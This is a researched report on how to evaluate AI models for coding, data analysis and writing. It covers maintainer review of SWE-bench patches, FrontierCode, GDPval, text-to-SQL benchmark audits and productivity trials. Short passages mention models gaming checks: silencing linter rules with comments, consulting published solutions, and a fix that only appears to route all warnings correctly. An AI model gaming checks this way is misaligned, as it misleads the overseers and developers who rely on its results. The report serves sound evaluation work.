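METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

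The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. The reviews differed from normal ones in a few ways. The projects' usual automatic tools did not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore whether a change included its own tests, and it removed leftover debugging files by hand, both of which favoured the models.

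METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption with the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks. Maintainers accepted a failed change for only one of these tasks, so false rejects by the tests can explain little of the result.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers can also reject good changes. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, or 32. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

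Adjusted acceptance = (share of AI changes accepted) / 0.68

A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If T is the test score and M the unadjusted acceptance rate, in percent:

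T − M = 34.9

T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

This gives T = 57.6 and M = 22.7, and the adjusted rate is 22.7 / 0.68, or 33.4. Out of 100 tasks, the average model passed the tests on about 58. Maintainers accepted about 23 of its changes, or 33 after the adjustment. The drop from 58 to 33 is about 42% of the changes that passed the tests, which METR's summary rounds to "roughly half".

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. It also depends on an acceptance rate estimated from only 47 human fixes, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in that estimate. Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, or 68%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR also warns that maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. If so, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller. But the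 gap would vanish only if the true acceptance rate for human fixes were about 40%, well below the plausible range.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their main objections into three groups:

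- The change did not fix the problem, or the fix had bugs.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- It worked, but the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

METR shows the size of each group only in a chart, but it describes how the groups shifted between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing changes to be functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

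An evaluator should treat a change that passes the tests without fixing the problem differently from one that works but repeats 40 lines already present elsewhere in the project. The first is a false accept, which better tests would catch. More tests of behaviour would not catch the repetition, because the code behaves correctly.

### The weaker result on progress

METR also examined whether maintainers' acceptance was rising as fast as test scores. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The result also depends on which models and projects are included. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way. For scikit-learn, acceptance was estimated to rise faster than test scores. However, the gap between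 test scores and acceptance rates themselves appeared in all three projects, including 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The study used only one scaffold, and the human fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the gap could be larger or smaller for bigger changes. Maintainers' standards may also shift as AI writes more of the code they read.

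The 24-point gap is good evidence that test scores can overstate how much usable code a model writes. It is a poor estimate for any model on sale at the end of 2026, because the study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Evidence on models from 2026

As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* page of shorter studies listed no repeat with newer models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down in advance what would make them merge a change, instead of reviewing each change.

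Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weights. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and an AI judge scores code quality. Two further checks would be easy to copy:

- Run the tests that the model wrote on the original, faulty code. They should fail, because a test that passes before the fix does not detect the fault. This would have exposed many of the tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.
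- Set limits on which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. This catches a model that rewrites half the project to fix one warning.

In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and wrote the rest directly to the screen. The output is identical, so no test of behaviour can detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

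When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The 34.3% is close to METR's adjusted 33.4% only by coincidence, since Lu and colleagues chose difficult tasks and used a weighted score. The results show that newer models still break maintainers' written rules on hard tasks. They don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because Lu and colleagues do not report how often changes passed the tests but failed the other criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a revision gives zero to runs that consulted published solutions, and Cognition's own leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

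*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used automatic tools to compare older and newer models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks, up from 108 for Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133, up from 79 for DeepSeek R1. To keep differences in task difficulty from distorting the comparison of code quality, the study examined only tasks that both models in a family had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. One tool searched the code for security and reliability problems, and another rated how easy it would be to maintain. Neither found a significant difference between the older and newer models' code.

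Code quality may still have improved. The first tool found no difference between the two models on most tasks, but such tools rarely find anything to report in a short fix and could easily miss a real improvement. METR's maintainers did see better code from Claude 4.5 Sonnet than from Claude 4 Opus. The safer conclusion is that a higher pass rate does not guarantee better code, and that a scanner alone is not enough to tell whether the code is better.

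### Correctness, instructions and votes

If developers care about more than correctness, test scores alone should predict their votes poorly. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 31 models. They wrote 30 instructions about how code should be written, such as keeping lines to 79 characters, limiting the number of branches per function, or formatting comments in a particular way. Each instruction came with a program that checks whether code follows it. They added these to two existing benchmarks, one of everyday programming tasks and one of contest problems.

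Each model then had two scores. F is the share of the original tasks it solved, and I is the share of tasks on which it followed one added instruction. The researchers combined them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

Combined score = α × I + (1 − α) × F

Arena's coding ratings for the models are based on more than 800,000 votes. The combined score matched these ratings best when both of its component scores counted. On the everyday tasks, the correlation with the ratings was highest at α = 0.4, and the correlation with the models' order was highest at α = 0.7.

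Combining the two scores can change which model ranks first. On the everyday tasks, o4-mini solved 52.28% and Claude 4 Opus 51.05%, but Claude 4 Opus followed the instruction 88.77% of the time and o4-mini 84.82%. With an α of 0.4, Claude 4 Opus leads the combined score by 66.1 to 65.3.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose α to fit the same ratings they then compared the mixture with. The best mixture can never do worse than either score alone, since α = 0 and α = 1 are among the options, so what matters is the size of the improvement. The improvement is clear, but the researchers did not test the chosen weight on new models. The jump from 0.4 to 0.7 also shows how loosely the data determine the weight. Arena's voters had not asked for 79-character lines, so models that follow such instructions may simply be better at following the instructions voters did give.

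Taken alone, the instruction-following score predicted votes better than the correctness score on everyday programming, but correctness was the better predictor on contest problems. Evaluators should therefore measure both and report them separately, rather than combine them using weights from this study.

The instructions also affect correctness. The models solved about 6% fewer tasks, in relative terms, when the request included five instructions. When given all five at once, no model followed them all on more than 47% of the everyday tasks. A company with its own style rules should include them in the test requests, because a model's score without them may be too high.

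### Votes after running the code

Reading two programs is a poor way to find out which one works. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where visitors compare code from two models. Before voting, they can run both programs, click through the resulting pages or games, and edit the code. The site shows neither result until both are ready, so a faster model gets no advantage. It collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, and the ranking uses the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user made at least two requests and the code had run.

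To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience rejudged 470 of these comparisons without seeing the original choice. They had up to ten minutes for each and had to run all the code. One agreed with the original votes in 80.4% of cases (kappa 0.61) and the other in 86.0% (kappa 0.72). The two experts agreed with each other in 83.2% (kappa 0.67), so the original voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

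This is reassuring about the votes, but it does not prove that running the code improved them, because nobody judged the same pairs from the code alone. The site's tests of AI judges are more direct evidence. Thirteen of 15 judges agreed with the human votes more often when they also received the results of running the code. GPT-4o's agreement, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Agreement fell for the other two judges, which are from the same family, in one case from 57.3% to 46.8%.

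Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run programs too, and still misjudged many of them. The tasks may explain much of the difference. More than half of the requests on BigCodeArena were for websites or games, where a fault is often visible, whereas the students had to find hidden errors in solutions to programming problems. In 72% of the recorded BigCodeArena sessions with a running page or game, visitors used it for 30 seconds or less.

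The ranking from these votes correlated at 0.68 with Arena's coding ranking and at 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a benchmark that uses tests. This fits with votes and tests measuring partly different things, but with at most ten models, the gap could easily be chance.

### A polished Sudoku that crashed

An automatic evaluation can also test an application for longer than most voters would. In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tests each web application by clicking through it while a program records which lines of code have run. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another model reads the code that has not run and suggests what to try next. AI judges then score the application on its looks, its usability and how well it meets the request.

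The researchers compared the resulting scores with human choices in 197 pairs of applications. People chose the higher-scoring application in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. As with other AI judges, agreement was lower when the scores were close. The scores matched the human choice in 48 of the 65 pairs with the closest scores, and in 49 of the 50 pairs whose scores were at least 0.75 standard units apart.

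The one miss among those 50 was a pair of Sudoku games. One had an attractive page but crashed when the player started a game, while the other looked plain but worked. The human rater chose the one that crashed. Six other people reviewed all the votes and corrected those they considered careless, but they left this one unchanged. An evaluator can't tell from the vote alone whether the rater cared more about looks or never pressed the start button. Recording what raters do before they vote can distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

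An application's looks and usability often diverge. The correlation between them was 0.85 across models but only 0.36 across individual applications. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first for looks and sixth for usability. A single vote on "which is better" mixes the two, so a company that needs a working booking page should ask about them separately.

There is reason for some caution about the 85.3%. The researchers work mainly at Tencent, whose own models are in the ranking, and they have not released the tasks or the code. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also scored its own applications. Replacing it with Gemini 3.7 Flash kept the order of 130 of the 136 pairs of models, so the ranking does not depend much on the choice of judge.

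### Preferred assistants and faster work

Developers may vote for an assistant because they expect it to save them time. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools save time in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet according to Dubach (2026), the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

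METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the estimates pointed towards a benefit:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, largely because developers' preference for using AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If the missing tasks are those where AI helps most, the true benefit is larger than the estimate. The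 cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

More recent figures are larger but less direct. In July 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. However, the amount of merged code is a weak measure of useful work, because a model can write more lines to do the same thing.

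The early trial shows that developers can be wrong about whether an assistant saves them time. They may still have had good reason to like it, because a tool can make work less tiring without making it faster. Because all of these figures compare AI with no AI, they cannot show whether the assistant that wins a blind vote saves more time than the one that loses, which a company choosing between two assistants needs to know.

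### A sequence for evaluating a coding model

A company choosing between two models for its booking system could start with the cheapest evidence and stop when the answer is clear enough for the decision:

1. Collect recent tasks from the company's own code and give both models the same instructions, including its style rules. If both models solve nearly all of the tasks or nearly none, the tasks cannot separate them.
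2. Run hidden tests and confirm that each test of a fix fails on the old code. If every strong attempt fails a task in the same way, suspect the test before the models, as the audits of SWE-Bench Pro showed. Use pass@1 if developers will receive a single attempt.
3. Run the linter, the security scanner and the project's build on every change that passes. If a model's warnings disappear, look at how. It may have added comments that switch the rules off.
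4. Have the developers who maintain the code review the passing changes blind, mixed with earlier changes by colleagues. If they reject many of their colleagues' changes, the standard is unclear or too strict. If they often find that a change does not work, return to the tests.
5. For anything with an interface, ask users to complete the main task in both versions before they choose. Include a version with a planted crash. If it wins votes, the raters are judging by appearance.
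6. Assign upcoming tasks to one model or the other at random, and measure the time until a colleague accepts the finished change. If developers hold back tasks or abandon those assigned to one model, the times are no longer comparable.

The fourth step needs more reviews than METR had for any one model. The company would need about 170 reviewed changes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 65%. METR had at most 63 test-passing changes per model, which was enough to estimate an average across models but not to rank similar models reliably.

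Tests and maintainer review can rank models differently. Suppose model A passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers accept half of the passing changes, while model B passes on 60% and maintainers accept 65%. A then produces 35 acceptable changes per 100 tasks and B produces 39, so B is the better choice if each change gets one review and no second attempt. If developers can send changes back, A may still save more time, because a rejected change that only needs a clearer function name takes two minutes to fix.

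## Evaluating data analysis

A program can check a company's reported revenue for last year by recomputing it, but it cannot check in the same way whether revenue was the right measure, whether the method suits the data, whether a chart misleads, or whether readers need a warning about missing records. A report can therefore answer the wrong question even when all its figures are correct. Human preference is also unreliable, because readers may prefer a well-presented report whose total is wrong.

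### Two defensible answers from one table

Suppose a manager gives two analysts this table and asks, "How much does our loyalty card add to a customer's monthly spending?"

| | Card holders | Their average spend | Other customers | Their average spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 300 | £100 | 100 | £80 |
| Occasional customers | 100 | £34 | 300 | £30 |

Card holders spend £41 more than other customers on average. Both analysts reject that figure, because most card holders are regulars, who spend more anyway. Comparing like with like, they find a difference of £20 for regular customers and £4 for occasional ones. They then combine the two differences in different ways:

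- The first analyst estimates what the card adds for the people who have it: (300 × £20 + 100 × £4) / 400 = £16.
- The second estimates what it would add for the people who don't: (100 × £20 + 300 × £4) / 400 = £8.

Both methods are defensible, and the manager's question does not favour either.

If the evaluator stores £16 as the only right answer, with a tolerance of 5%, the check accepts any answer from £15.20 to £16.80. It passes the first analyst and fails the second, which is a false reject. It also passes a third analyst who uses the second method, misreads £30 as £20 and gets £15.50.

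An expert rater could accept both £16 and £8 and prefer the one that fits the manager's next decision, which is £8 if the company is thinking of giving everyone a card. The expert might also mark down both reports for not warning that people who take a card may have been planning to spend more anyway. But an expert who reads only the reports would see nothing wrong with £15.50, because the method is sound and the mistake is visible only in the table.

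A more precise question would make the answer easier to check. If the manager asks about customers without a card, only £8 is correct. But the evaluation then no longer tests whether a model can choose a suitable method, which may be what the manager most needs.

Trained researchers also disagree in this way. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Neither the teams' expertise nor other researchers' ratings of their analyses explained the spread. A check with one reference answer would have failed many of these teams,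 and keeping only the best-rated analyses would still have left a range of estimates.

### How current benchmarks check answers

Most data-analysis benchmarks avoid the problem by asking questions that are meant to have one answer. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on making data-analysis agents easier to verify, describes several. In InfiAgent-DABench, a model analyses one data file and returns a value or a short group of values in a fixed format. DSBench adds related tables and supporting documents. DABstep pairs data from a payments business with its written policies, so a model has to find the right rule before calculating anything.

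*DataSpace* (2026) asks for a complete table instead of a single number and scores it as right or wrong. Asking for a table covers more of the work, but a nearly correct table scores zero, the same as an empty one.

*VeriGraph* uses TableBench, a set of questions about single tables, but leaves out the visualisation questions because plots need a separate grading method. *DSAEval* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 641 real data-science problems and notes that such problems often have no standard answer. The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) reports that evaluation is gradually moving from correct answers towards the quality, reliability and efficiency of the whole analysis.

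Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes one of the most recent benchmarks, which has 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, on subjects from healthcare spending to river levels. The benchmark still checks only the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs each question five times and counts it as solved only if all five answers are right. This measure, called pass^5, is much stricter than pass@5, which requires only one right answer. The company reasons that an analyst's answer is of little use if someone has to check it every time.

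According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an AI judge compares each answer with a human-written reference. A program also compares the numbers and passes the answer if they match in value, unit and precision, even if the judge rejected it. The program cannot fail an answer, so writing "4.2 million" instead of "4,200,000" does not by itself cause a false rejection. This is a sensible way to combine the two checks, although the judge can still make mistakes on answers that the program does not pass.

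Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* page lists the latest scores. Each measure has a different leader.

| Measure | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All five attempts right (pass^5) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.5% |
| Average share of attempts right (pass@1) | Inkling 2 Small | 71.3% |
| At least one attempt right (pass@5) | Inkling 2 Mini | 91.3% |

A score of 62.5% is 50 of 80 questions, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 72%. Models a few points apart may therefore be equally good.

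The difference between the measures also suggests how the errors were distributed. When the benchmark launched in August 2026, GPT-5.5 was right on 66% of attempts and solved 50% of questions on all five attempts. If it had a 66% chance of solving each question on any attempt, it would have solved only 13% of questions (0.66⁵) all five times. Its errors were concentrated in half of the questions, where it was right on about a third of attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was less consistent, solving 81% of questions at least once but only 41% every time.

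Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and kept to it. A question with two reasonable readings could produce failures that look the same, so the figure depends on how clear the questions are. That is hard for outsiders to judge, because Artificial Analysis keeps the questions private to prevent contamination. Models also submit only the value, without explanation, so a high score is no evidence that they would mention an important caveat.

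### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model turns a question in ordinary English into an SQL query. A check runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. The check's reliability therefore depends on the quality of the reference query.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two of these benchmarks. An AI agent first tested each example by running queries on the database. Two researchers independently reviewed every example it flagged, and the team discussed any disagreements. The researchers then looked for similar errors elsewhere and, for one benchmark, added errors found in an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD Mini-Dev examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider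 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the database | 152 | 44 |
| The example relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| The question has several readings or an unclear output | 78 | 18 |

One Spider question asks for the weather near a particular point, but the reference query swaps latitude and longitude. A BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, and the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. Another BIRD question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, which could come from either of two tables.

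The last row of the table is closest to the loyalty-card problem. It covers about 16% of all BIRD examples and 15% of Spider examples. In these cases, the reference answer may be one of several good ones, so 52.8% is not the share of reference answers that are plainly wrong. The audit could also have missed faults, because nobody reviewed every example that the agent had passed. The Spider figure is for the August 2025 reference queries, which the benchmark's developers updated that October.

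To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set and found that 48 needed correction. They then ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and systems moved five places on average.

| System | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
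| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

With only 100 examples, some changes in rank could be due to chance. But the ranking on the original 100 examples correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set of 1,534, and at only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected examples. The small sample therefore reproduced the old leaderboard fairly well, and most of the change came from the corrections.

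The corrections changed some of the questions and background notes as well as the reference queries. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, with 26 answers changing from wrong to right. For 12 of these, the researchers had corrected only the reference query, and 11 of CHESS's original queries already matched the corrected version, so those 11 had been false rejects. For the other 14, the researchers had also changed the question or its background notes, so CHESS may have benefited from clearer instructions.

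The audit also found false accepts. Another system lost two passes after the corrections because it had counted duplicate records, as had the person who wrote the reference query. In six examples, wrong queries happened to give the right result on the existing data, so the researchers added rows to the database to make the results differ. Evaluators can do the same for any calculation. If a program still reports last year's revenue correctly after someone adds a refund and a duplicate sale to the data, it is less likely to have been right by luck.

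### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is the main preference study of professional work, including spreadsheets and written reports. It describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. A typical expert would need about seven hours per task.

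For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's. They received the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choice. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

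Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The standard error is between 1.1 points (if all judgments were independent) and 3.4 points (if the nine judgments of each task always agreed).

Newer results are much higher. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the best model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI says the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. That figure is better for supporting a claim that a model beats professionals.

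The comparison favours models in one respect, because the requests contain most of the information they need. Reviewers considered 89% of the tasks well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GDPval therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can work out which question to answer. Its tasks also exclude work that depends on conversations with colleagues or on proprietary software.

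A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In about 29% of these ratings, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% where using it would have been catastrophic. In 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the rest, just under half, the work was usable but the professional's was better. For data analysis, a company might reasonably choose a model that wins less often but makes fewer catastrophic mistakes.

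Checking the work takes up much of the time that a model saves. If an expert reviews a deliverable once and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not better than a professional's, the expected time is:

Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand

GPT-5 took about 5 minutes per task and won 39.0% of comparisons. An expert took 109 minutes to review its work and 404 minutes to do the task by hand. If the expert reviews every deliverable and redoes the 61% that don't win, the average is about 360 minutes per task. That makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand, although the model alone was 90 times as fast. This estimate understates the speedup when the expert could repair a usable deliverable instead of starting again, and overstates it when a serious mistake gets through the review.

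### Agreement between experts and the automated grader

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap looks small partly because of how the researchers counted ties. They coded a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0, and defined agreement as:

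Agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

When one grader calls a comparison a tie and another picks a winner, they count as agreeing 50%. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50% agreement with any expert. The experts scored 21 points above that minimum, and the automated grader scored 16 points above it, about three-quarters as much.

Weak models also raise the average agreement rates. Experts rated GPT-4o's work as better than the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader could often agree with them by always choosing the professional. Both agreement rates were highest for the less capable models, so the averages are a poor guide to agreement when comparing two strong models.

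The grader agreed least with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, although shared weaknesses could have the same effect. The grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access or fonts that the professional had used but the grader lacked. The researchers recommend human experts and do not treat the grader as a full substitute for them.

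### How far presentation drives the result

Claude Opus 4.1 won more often than the other models in every file format except plain text, where GPT-5 led. According to experts' explanations, Claude stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude's lead in spreadsheets, slides and PDFs may have come largely from how its files looked.

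The comparison by format cannot prove this, because people in different occupations produce different types of file. For example, a plain-text task may be a reply to a customer, while a spreadsheet may contain a budget. Formatting errors can also be real faults. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and readers cannot use a figure hidden behind one.

A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of presentation. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to turn its files into images, inspect them and correct any problems. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also told it to check that it had done everything requested, so some of the gain may have come from better content. But most PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting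 errors, so perfect formatting might have raised the win rate further.

A later model shows the same tension. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on factual criteria and analytical quality in one set of office tasks, but worse on presentation. On an adapted version of GDPval, it scored about 45 Elo points lower, so judges would prefer the older model about 56% of the time. Presentation may explain some of this drop, but GPT-6 Astra may also have worked less thoroughly, since it took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

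To separate the quality of the analysis from its presentation, an evaluator can copy each report's text and figures into the same plain template. One group of experts then compares the originals, and another compares the plain versions. If model A wins 60% of comparisons between the originals and 48% between the plain versions, its whole lead came from presentation.

### AI judges in place of the experts

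The adapted version is now called GDPval-AA v2.1, and AI judges do all the grading. Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 public tasks, but compares models with each other instead of with a professional. For each comparison, it picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, with documents converted into text and images.

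Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each score has a margin of about ±26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. A nine-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.3%. One of the judges is from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and decides about a third of the comparisons. If that judge favoured Claude in four extra comparisons per hundred it decided, this could account for the whole lead. It is unknown whether the judge favours Claude.

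These ratings cannot be converted into the original GDPval percentages, because no professional's work is rated. The gaps between the models' ratings could be the same whether all the models did better work than a professional or none did.

The other set of office tasks, AA-Briefcase, avoids some of the confusion between content and appearance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page describes 91 tasks in four simulated projects, including one in data science. AI judges score each deliverable against a rubric, then compare deliverables on analytical quality and, separately, on presentation. The headline score combines all three results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first at 1,811, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, third on GDPval-AA, is twelfth. The two benchmarks use different tasks, tools and scoring, and neither ranking can replace a test on a company's own data.

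### Dividing the work between checks and experts

To compare two models on data analysis, a company can ask each for a report, a separate table of the main figures and the code that produced them. A program then runs the code on a clean copy of the data and compares the results with the table and the report. This works even when several methods are defensible, because it tests whether each figure follows from the model's chosen method. In the loyalty-card example, £16 and £8 would both pass. If the third analyst's code contained £20 where the data has £30, £15.50 would pass too, so the program should also run the code on altered data. Changing the £30 to £40 should change the answer, but code with the £20 typed in would still give £15.50.

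For figures with one right answer, such as total revenue, the evaluator can also store a reference value once two people have independently arrived at it.

Experts should then judge the method, the interpretation, the charts and the caveats. It helps to ask about these before asking for an overall preference. It also helps to have the experts write down what decision the analysis is for, because two experts who choose different reports may simply have had different decisions in mind.

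Evaluators also need to be able to open the data. GDPval's experts received the reference files, but the AI judges that apply AA-Briefcase's rubrics see only the deliverable and the criteria, and are instructed not to fail a citation just because they cannot check it. These judges can catch a wrong figure if the rubric includes the right one, but they could not discover that a model had left half of the customers out of its analysis unless someone had anticipated the mistake.

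Experts may not use the data even when they have access to it. The evaluator can check whether they do by planting an error, such as leaving a month of sales out of one report's calculations. If few experts notice the error, they may need more time or a list of the steps most worth checking.

Expert time is the main limit. Each comparison takes over an hour, so collecting the 780 decisive votes needed to detect a 55% preference would take more than 780 hours. A company can save some of that time by running the checks first and sending experts only the tasks on which both reports pass. A report with a serious numerical error should then count as a loss against one without, and the company should publish the number of such cases. If it dropped these cases instead, a model that often miscalculates but writes well could come out ahead.

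## Evaluating writing

A program can check a text's length, its format, any required words and any fact that appears in a source. Readers have to judge whether the voice suits the subject, whether the structure works and whether they want to keep reading. How much readers have to judge depends on the kind of writing.

Editing is the easiest writing task to check, because the result can be compared with the original. Suppose an evaluator puts ten spelling errors into a clean 500-word report and asks two models to correct them and change nothing else. A program can list every change. If model A fixes nine errors and alters four other words, and model B fixes all ten but rewrites 60 other words, B has ignored the instruction to change nothing else, though its version may read better.

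Functional documents, such as minutes or manuals, also contain many facts to check. A program can compare the names and deadlines in minutes with a list of what the meeting decided, but someone who missed the meeting is a better judge of whether the minutes are clear.

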